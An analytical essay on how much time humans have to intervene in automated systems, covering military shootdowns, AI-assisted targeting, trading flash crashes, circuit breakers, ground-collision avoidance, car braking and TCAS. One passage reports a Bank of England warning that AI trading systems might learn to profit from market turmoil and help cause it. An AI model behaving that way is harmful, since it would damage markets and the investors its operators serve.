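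How much proof a captain should require before firing depends on what else the contact might be. In 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors. Suppose a real attacker would also kill 37 people if the captain held fire. If a mistaken shot would kill a two-person jet crew, firing saves lives on average once the chance of an attack exceeds 2/(2 + 37), or about 5 per cent. If it would destroy an airliner with 290 people on board, the chance must exceed 290/(290 + 37), or about 89 per cent. These thresholds would be lower if the captain put the crew's lives first or if an attack could kill more than 37. But one officer on the Vincennes suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week. Crowe gives that possibility too little weight in his argument.

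### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three people aboard the two jets. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot operates in much more crowded airspace than Safeguard, the system from which engineers adapted the automatic mode. Safeguard defended against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where airliners and friendly jets were not a concern.

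The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. It also found that the crew's training had focused on general types of threat rather than on spotting false alarms. This is a clear case of automation bias, but Hawley blames the Army more than the crew, because commanders had taught operators to trust the system without question while reducing their training and experience.

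Before the second shootdown, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the same order allowed them to fire at once, without the second look. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the F-18 and shot it down.

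An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this recommendation reflects hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had hit a jet. Hawley has some stake in this explanation, having warned about the automatic mode in 1992, but that was before the war, so hindsight cannot have shaped the warning.

After the second loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively put Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done. The Army later changed its training so that crews question the system's classifications, though Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occur in tests when events do not follow the script.

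| Case | What the equipment indicated | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft climbing on a civilian route | Acted on a false spoken report of a descent |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Accepted the wrong classification |
| Patriot and F-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Readied launchers that then fired automatically |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets as "unknown" | Took them for missiles, unaware of the IFF fault |

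No single rule about trusting machines would have prevented all four incidents. Greater reliance on the recorded data might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crews relied on their system too much. The Gettysburg's crew needed to know which parts of their tactical picture were unreliable that night. General advice to be more sceptical, or less, therefore helps little unless the crew can quickly tell how far to trust each reading.

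*Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to decisions made years earlier, when contractors design software and operators comment only near the end. Hawley, for example, recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway. The argument is based on three accidents and one success, which is not enough to tell how many systems developed the same way worked safely. The Gettysburg case partly supports the argument, because many ships went to sea with the same fault in their IFF software. But the Navy corrected such faults after the shootdown, so a problem found late is not always too expensive to fix.

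### Choosing targets in advance

An air-defence crew has only until an incoming missile arrives to decide. Officers who choose whom or what to attack often have hours or days, and any pressure to hurry may come from their own side.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target and contributing nothing except formal approval. Officers reportedly checked mainly that the target was a man. The sources said an earlier check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time.

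If 10 names in every 100 are wrong and nearly all of those belong to men, checking the target's sex will remove almost none of the errors. The officers may have had time for a better check. An officer with 40 names to review in a day would need about 13 minutes at 20 seconds per name, and less than seven hours at ten minutes per name. Finding a suspect can be urgent because people move, but an officer can check who the suspect is before anyone finds them. On this account, the reviews were short because of how many targets commanders wanted and how many staff they assigned to check them.

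The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal and military criteria. The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but both could be right about the reviews, since an army can require an independent check that an officer carries out in 20 seconds. Salatino's experiment with military cadets does not show how many wrong targets such a quick check would catch.

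Reporting on the war between the United States and Iran describes the scale of targeting better than how people checked the targets. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Maven, a US military targeting system that used Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. People may have spent more or less time than that reviewing each target, because many worked in parallel and planners had prepared targets before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said that AI tools reduced some work from hours or days to seconds, and that people always made the final decision to fire. If preparation speeds up that much and careful review does not, commanders must add many more reviewers, let targets queue, or have reviewers spend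 less time on each one.

More time does not help a reviewer who sees only old information. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that a preliminary US inquiry had blamed outdated targeting data for an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The report did not establish that AI had chosen the target. A reviewer who spent an hour on the same data might still have approved the target, and a recent photograph would have been more useful than the extra time.

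### Correct decisions that nobody counted

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly jets, by Hawley's count. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the same war, which makes the losses about one in 20,000 flights. Hawley's count gives the rate of mistakes per engagement, and the Board's gives the rate per flight. Comparing crews or equipment would require a different figure, the share of confusing contacts that crews judged correctly.

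The Navy has not published that figure for the Red Sea either. Houthi forces had tried to attack its ships more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg shooting, and The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official as saying that the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones around that time. But without a count of the friendly aircraft that crews recognised under similar conditions, nobody outside the Navy can tell whether the captain was unusually careless or unlucky. Nor can anyone show that newer versions of Aegis have made such errors rarer since 1988. The Navy also redacted many of the investigators' conclusions, including the penalties, so outsiders cannot check whether it treated faults in equipment and people consistently.

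Early official accounts deserve particular caution. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving and was outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's investigation contradicted both points. The government had adopted the crew's mistaken view of events. Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. In one of the latest cases, US Central Command has confirmed that another American aircraft mistakenly brought down an F-16 on 4 December 2026, but it is still investigating why. In another, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) does not explain why Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March.

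Mistakes in target selection are even harder to count than mistakes in air defence. A pilot under fire from a friendly ship can call on the radio, and the Navy knows which of its jets are missing. But when an army kills someone it has wrongly identified as a militant, its records may list the strike as a success.

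## Trading records and the effects of market halts

Stock exchanges record every order and trade, often to the microsecond, whereas an army may never learn how many of its targets were mistakes. Researchers can therefore study how trading computers interact in intervals too short for anyone to intervene, on ordinary days as well as disastrous ones. The main gap is that public data rarely identify the traders.

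### Crashes shorter than a second

On 4 November 2009, a US share with the symbol ABK fell by 14 per cent in 25 milliseconds, in 20 consecutive steps, according to *Study links ultrafast machine trading with risk of crash* (Owano, 2012). In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices for such events. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the equivalent rise. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 events between 2006 and 2011, or roughly a dozen every trading day.

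The sizes of crashes and spikes that lasted longer than about a second fitted a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by a constant factor. The fit broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds or spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. Johnson and colleagues note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and conclude that people stop influencing prices at around this timescale.

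Johnson and colleagues explain the change with a model of crowding. Each trader looks at the last *m* price moves and follows whichever of its strategies has worked best recently. The model has 2^(*m*+1) strategies. If traders greatly outnumber strategies, many of them use the same one and buy or sell together. Very fast algorithms have to be simple, so the researchers assume that these algorithms use a short price history. With 1,000 traders and a history of three moves, there are 16 strategies, and the paper's formula gives a typical price swing of at least 144 units. A history of ten moves gives 2,048 strategies and a swing of about 23.

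The model reproduces frequent, abrupt jumps, but the data do not show which strategies anyone was using. The change in pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems. The events longer than a second all fell between 1 and 1.5 seconds and were far fewer than the shorter ones, and a small sample makes it harder to reject any curve.

The ordinary way orders are filled can produce the same price record. Suppose buyers have orders in place for 100 shares at each of eleven prices, from $50.00 down to $49.50. A single order to sell 1,100 shares immediately would fill them all, and the price would fall ten times in a row, by a total of 1 per cent. That meets the definition of a crash without any algorithm reacting to another.

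Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 events in four volatile months and found that 68 per cent began with *intermarket sweep orders*. A trader who sends one agrees to fill the best displayed price on every exchange at once. The rest of the order can then trade through the waiting orders on one exchange, even if other exchanges have better prices further down their lists. In one crash in Goldman Sachs shares, 57 of the 58 trades were marked as sweeps. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In about 60 per cent, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5 per cent. Their data gave times only to the nearest second, and algorithms also send large orders, so neither study shows that people started most of the events.

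More recent data point to a shortage of waiting orders. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 among a similar group in 2021. A third of the 2021 events occurred on 28 January, when traders who had bet on falling prices were rushing to buy, and most of those were in American Airlines shares. The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before an event, a sign that traders had withdrawn orders.

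Fast traders can still make a crash worse. *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025) found no evidence that high-frequency firms trigger extreme price shocks, but found that they add to the imbalance once a shock is under way. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, linked such events in 2014 and 2015 to hybrid firms, which trade mainly for clients but may use similar technology. *High-frequency trading during flash crashes* found that slower traders, attracted by the low prices, supplied the missing orders.

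In the trading records, prices often jump faster than a person can respond, whatever the cause. Many of these jumps reverse without intervention. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but about 30 per cent had reversed by less than a fifth dozens of trades later.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash lasted minutes rather than milliseconds and affected the whole US share market. It began in the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The table draws on MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reprints an edited summary of the official report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The high-frequency traders in the table are firms that use computers to trade very rapidly and seldom hold much for long.

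| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price falls by about 3 per cent; high-frequency traders start to sell contracts they bought earlier |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
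| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then begins to recover |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares keep falling, a few to one cent, before most recover |

The fund's program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours. Volume was a poor measure of how many buyers there were. In the last seconds before the pause, less than 1 per cent of the high-frequency traders' volume added to their holdings. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to about $58 million.

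Automatic pauses at trading firms then disrupted trading in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or unknown news. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed the buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Some firms went back to manual trading and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Spain's wind and solar plants similarly worsened the 2025 blackout by disconnecting to protect themselves.

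Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that during the exchange's five-second pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades until it held an auction like the one that opens each day. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market has collapsed, but long enough for computers to send new orders and for a trader who already knows what a share index is worth to decide to buy.

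### What caused the crash, and what ended it

The official report attributed the plunge to the large sale in an already nervous market. The exchange disagreed and blamed worrying news, according to the Lincoln Daily News, but it operated the E-mini market and so had an interest in how the plunge was explained. In 2015 US prosecutors identified another suspect, Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel.

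In a different paper, *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) checked this charge against every recorded order in the E-mini. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relation to later price movements, and judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. Later that year, Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but his plea does not establish how those orders affected the market.

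Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. They and the slower market makers never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, a small fraction of the fund's sale. The market could run out of buyers even if their programs worked as designed. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, point to a break in the link between markets. Traders normally buy the E-mini when it is cheap compared with shares, which brings in buyers from elsewhere. If they stop, a large seller has to depend on the buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares in which this link broke first were also the first to crash.

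What ended the crash is as uncertain as what started it. The market recovered straight after the pause, but Aldrich and colleagues noticed another change at almost the same moment. Reports of trades in a large share fund had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label them as delayed, so traders could once again tell which prices were current. In the draft, this explanation is tentative, and the pause may have made it possible. Because the two changes came almost together and their effects can't be tested separately, the flash crash suggests, but does not prove, that five extra seconds saved the market.

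### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Staff at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had far longer to act. Before trading opened on 1 August 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of its order-routing computers but missed the eighth. On the eighth, an instruction meant for the new software triggered an old, defective function, which kept sending orders because it could not detect that earlier ones had been filled.

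According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight's computers turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

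The SEC found that an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 automated emails before the market opened, each identifying an error in the router. The first went out at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the opening. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a legal summary, explains that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and that nobody reviewed them in time. Knight therefore had more than two hours in which to act, but for most of that time nobody knew there was a decision to make.

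Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but not why, and they kept the system running while they looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven computers where it worked, which made things worse because incoming orders then triggered the defective function on those machines too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they acted on a mistaken diagnosis, and having more time only increased the damage.

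Knight could have stopped the losses without finding the faulty code. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to the controls that could block orders. The shares bought and sold short came to about $6.65 billion, or nearly $150 million a minute. At that average pace, a connected limit would have blocked further orders after about a second.

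### The rush before a halt

After the flash crash, US regulators tried pausing trading in individual shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. They later added price limits, which block trades outside a band around the recent average price and start a pause if the price stays at the edge of the band. The limits stop a share from trading at one cent, but can cause trouble when many shares pause at different times. On 24 August 2015, US markets had nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it owned were not trading, so fewer of them traded to correct its price.

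The market-wide circuit breaker that China introduced in January 2016 failed more clearly. A 5 per cent fall in the main index stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the breaker's first day, the index reached the 7 per cent limit about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached that limit about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

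The likely reason is that investors saw the halt coming. Someone who may be unable to sell in ten minutes has a reason to sell now, and that selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how it can arise even among investors who calculate correctly. In the paper's model, optimistic investors borrow to hold extra shares. They could not reduce that risk during a halt, so they sell as one approaches, and the price drops towards what pessimists will pay. Volatility rises sharply as the price nears the level that triggers the halt.

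In a simple random-walk model, higher volatility alone can make an index much more likely to reach the limit. Suppose an index is 2 per cent above the limit with an hour of trading left, and typically moves by about 1 per cent in an hour. It has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching the limit. If nervous trading doubles the size of its moves, the chance rises to 32 per cent, even without a downward trend.

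China also had daily price limits on individual shares, which seem to have interacted with the market-wide circuit breaker. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of shares that hit their upper limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of the limit was six times as strong when the index came within 3 per cent of the market-wide trigger.

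Investors in China had reasons to sell besides the breaker. A temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and prices fell by about 5 per cent on 11 January, after the breaker had been removed. In the United States, the market-wide breaker did not trip in the flash crash, when the Dow Jones index was down 9.16 per cent at its lowest, but a later version with a first limit of 7 per cent stopped trading four times in March 2020. A working group from the exchanges judged that those halts had calmed the market, and none led to a second halt on the same day. The exchanges were assessing their own rules, and Chen asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether it was necessary to pause so often during a major economic shock. But the wider gap between the US limits probably helped. After a first halt in China, a further fall of 2 percentage points would end the day's trading, whereas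 in the United States the next limit was 6 points away and led only to another pause.

Changing what triggers a halt may also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, again in a model, that a halt triggered by volatility rather than a fixed price weakens the magnet effect, since investors have no particular price at which they expect trading to stop. The right length for a halt depends on what people need to do during it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the E-mini's five-second halt had worked well, but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news. Traders can replace missing orders in seconds, but need much longer to decide how a war or a bank failure affects the value of shares.

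### Auctions instead of races

Another approach is to slow the market all the time. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued that continuous trading rewards tiny advantages in speed. Suppose six equally fast firms see the same news, which makes one firm's displayed offer too cheap. That firm tries to cancel its offer while the other five try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm loses the race five times in six. It protects itself by quoting worse prices to everyone.

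The proposed remedy is the *frequent batch auction*. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all at one price that balances supply and demand. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals gains an advantage only if news arrives in the last thousandth of that interval. If the news arrives earlier, every firm can respond in time, so they have to compete on price.

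Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. In the largest British shares, races took place about once a minute and most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about a fifth of trading, and six firms won more than four-fifths of them. The researchers estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by about 17 per cent. Their findings confirm that the problem exists, but the saving is untested because London did not switch to batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange did use batch auctions, most recently every five seconds, until it moved to continuous trading in 2020. Its long use of them shows that a large market can run on batch auctions, but doesn't show that they work better than continuous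 trading.

A person cannot think in a tenth of a second, let alone in the 350 microseconds by which the US exchange IEX delays incoming orders. Delays this short should be judged on whether they remove the reward for speed, because letting people intervene requires a pause of minutes. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) argues that policymakers lacked the science to predict how delaying one exchange would affect the network around it.

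### AI traders and crowding

Regulators now worry that trading systems based on similar AI models will crowd into the same positions. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England warned that such systems might act alike under stress, and that some might learn that they can profit from turmoil and help to cause it. The Bank described these as risks that could develop and did not claim to have observed them in market data.

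Early experiments are more reassuring about herding, in which traders follow the crowd rather than their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding studies with language models as the traders. The models followed the crowd less than people did in the original studies and relied more on their own information, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. But a thousand copies of one model that read the same news may all decide to sell without copying each other, much as Johnson's simple algorithms do when they share a strategy.

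### Where nobody can cancel the trade

Trading is unusually easy to stop because an exchange can halt everyone at once, and a pause does not create the physical danger it would in a fire or in flight. The exchange can also cancel some trades afterwards, but only within limits, because cancelling a trade takes money from whoever was on the other side. Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 154 shares, and the firm bore almost all of its loss.

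A power grid has to keep running while people think, and an aircraft in a stall or a missile in flight cannot be paused either. A halt helps in these cases only early on, while there is still a safe state to enter. Software is a partial exception, because an operator can freeze an AI agent and restore a database from a backup but cannot recall a file that the agent has published.

The magnet effect carries over only where participants know about the limit and gain by acting first. Water in a reactor does not heat up faster because an automatic shutdown is near, but drivers speed up at an amber light, and companies might hurry their work before an announced pause in AI development. Knight's failure is the easiest to imagine elsewhere, since any organisation can write a sensible limit and fail to connect it to the machine it is meant to stop.

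## Field records of systems that act before a person can

A market halt only stops trading, but some automatic systems briefly take control, do one task that a person would be too slow to do, and then return control. Aircraft and cars have had such systems for years. Their records include a dozen fighter pilots saved and two airliner crashes that killed 346 people.

### Pulling up at the last moment

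Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have fainted in a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the US Air Force's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself.

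According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and compares its projected path with a stored terrain map. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately. When that path would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog, and Air Combat Command's published requirements allow it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

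An automatic recovery system can be less intrusive than a warning because it doesn't have to allow time for the pilot to react. Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, and so loses 125 metres of height every second. If levelling the wings takes one second and a 5 g pull-up loses another 210 metres, the system can wait until the aircraft is about 340 metres above the ground. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound at about 590 metres. A pilot who routinely starts to pull out at 450 metres would hear a false warning on every dive but would never set off the automatic recovery.

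Before the Air Force installed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), testers flew about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The first aircraft received the system in September 2014. Air Force Magazine described an early save in which it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing dive a split second before it would have hit the ground. Thuloweit describes another in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, in which the system rescued a trainee who had lost consciousness.

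AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, by the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, gives the totals as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The figures may differ only because the two organisations last updated them at different times. Counting a save requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done. This is fairly easy because the system triggers late, when a pilot who has not yet begun to pull up has almost no time left.

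Neither tally includes unnecessary recoveries or crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. A dozen saves cannot confirm that figure, because even if the system had never failed in 12 such emergencies, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22 per cent. The system also relies on a terrain map, which does not show other aircraft. The Air Force has developed a separate system to avoid those.

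### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system monitors the road with cameras, radar or both. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the system brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently.

An automatic braking system in a car can't always wait as long as Auto GCAS does. To avoid hitting a stationary car, it must start braking *v*/(2*a*) seconds before it would hit, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the rate of slowing. With hard braking at 9 metres per second squared, that is 0.87 seconds at 35 miles per hour and 1.5 seconds at 62. A driver who swerves two metres instead, with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, needs about 0.9 seconds at either speed. At 35 miles per hour, the system can therefore wait until it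 is too late to swerve. At 62, it must brake more than half a second before that point, when the driver may still be planning to steer round the obstacle.

The newest large estimate of the benefits comes from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines nine carmakers' equipment records with police reports from 16 US states for 2016 to 2023. Nobody knows how far each car had travelled, so the researchers compared crashes in which a car hit the one in front with crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind:

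reduction = 1 − (striking / struck, with the system) / (striking / struck, without it).

If cars without the system hit 100 others for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with it hit 51, the reduction is 49 per cent. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. For pedestrians and cyclists, they compared cars that had pedestrian braking with cars that did not, though some of those had the ordinary system.

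| Type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle in front, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Hitting the vehicle in front, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Hitting the vehicle in front, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% |

Some of the 49 per cent reduction presumably came from drivers who braked in time themselves, because every car with automatic braking also had a collision warning. The estimate would also be too high if automatic braking caused other drivers to run into the back of these cars more often. If that happened 5 per cent more often, a true reduction of 46.6 per cent would appear as 49.1. On the other hand, PARTS knew only whether the factory had fitted the system, and some drivers had probably switched it off, which would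 make the estimate too low. These problems are unlikely to account for the whole reduction.

The systems are also improving. The estimated reduction rose from 45.5 per cent for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 per cent for 2021 to 2023. *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports a bigger change in track tests. At speeds up to 35 miles per hour, 2024 models avoided every collision, while 2017 and 2018 models avoided 51 per cent. A test track has no rain, glare or cluttered background, which may be why the gain on real roads is smaller.

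### Braking for nothing

Even a very accurate automatic braking system can brake needlessly, because it makes so many checks. A system that checks the road ten times a second during 400 hours of driving a year makes 14.4 million checks. If one check in a million falsely detected an obstacle and the system braked each time, the car would brake needlessly about 14 times a year. Lorry drivers have told US regulators of braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*.

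In *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), NHTSA opened a deeper investigation of about 295,000 Hondas after 475 reports of needless braking, three of which alleged a crash. A larger inquiry covers 2.99 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*. NHTSA's *Investigation EA24002* lists 1,294 complaints about those cars, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Honda suggested that some owners did not understand the system's limits. Many owners replied that dealers could not reproduce the fault or had called the braking normal. Both may be right, since a system can work as designed and still brake when the driver sees no reason to.

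In the larger inquiry, about one complaint in 40 alleged a crash. The true share of false activations that end in a crash is probably much lower, because people are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt. Even if one in 40 did end in a crash, a system could brake needlessly dozens of times for each collision it prevented without causing more crashes than it prevented. Drivers would probably switch the system off well before false braking became that frequent.

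By the end of 2023, the 20 carmakers that had promised to fit automatic braking had put it in at least 95 per cent of their new US vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The US rule therefore mainly sets how well the braking must work. NHTSA adopted the rule in May 2024 and made small changes that November in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Its main requirements, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, are that from September 2029 new cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, brake automatically at up to 90, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

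On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the proposal. The carmakers' trade association has sued to block the rule, which it calls practically impossible to meet with available technology. A road safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The arithmetic of swerving suggests that the carmakers' objection has some merit at 62 miles per hour, but it does not excuse poor detection of pedestrians in the dark.

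### Opposite orders over Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. If one will come too close, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Two aircraft on a collision course have to move in different directions, so when both have TCAS, their units coordinate by radio to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

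The pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves. TCAS is designed for pilots who begin within 5 seconds of its first instruction, and within 2.5 seconds if it strengthens that instruction. Distracted drivers often need longer than that to take over a car, but pilots following TCAS do not have to work out where the other aircraft is. With 25 seconds' warning, a crew that responds after 5 seconds and climbs at 1,500 feet a minute gains about 460 feet. If the crew spends 15 seconds discussing what to do, it gains only about 210 feet.

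On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Russian Tupolev airliner were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
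| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are descending on a TCAS instruction |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

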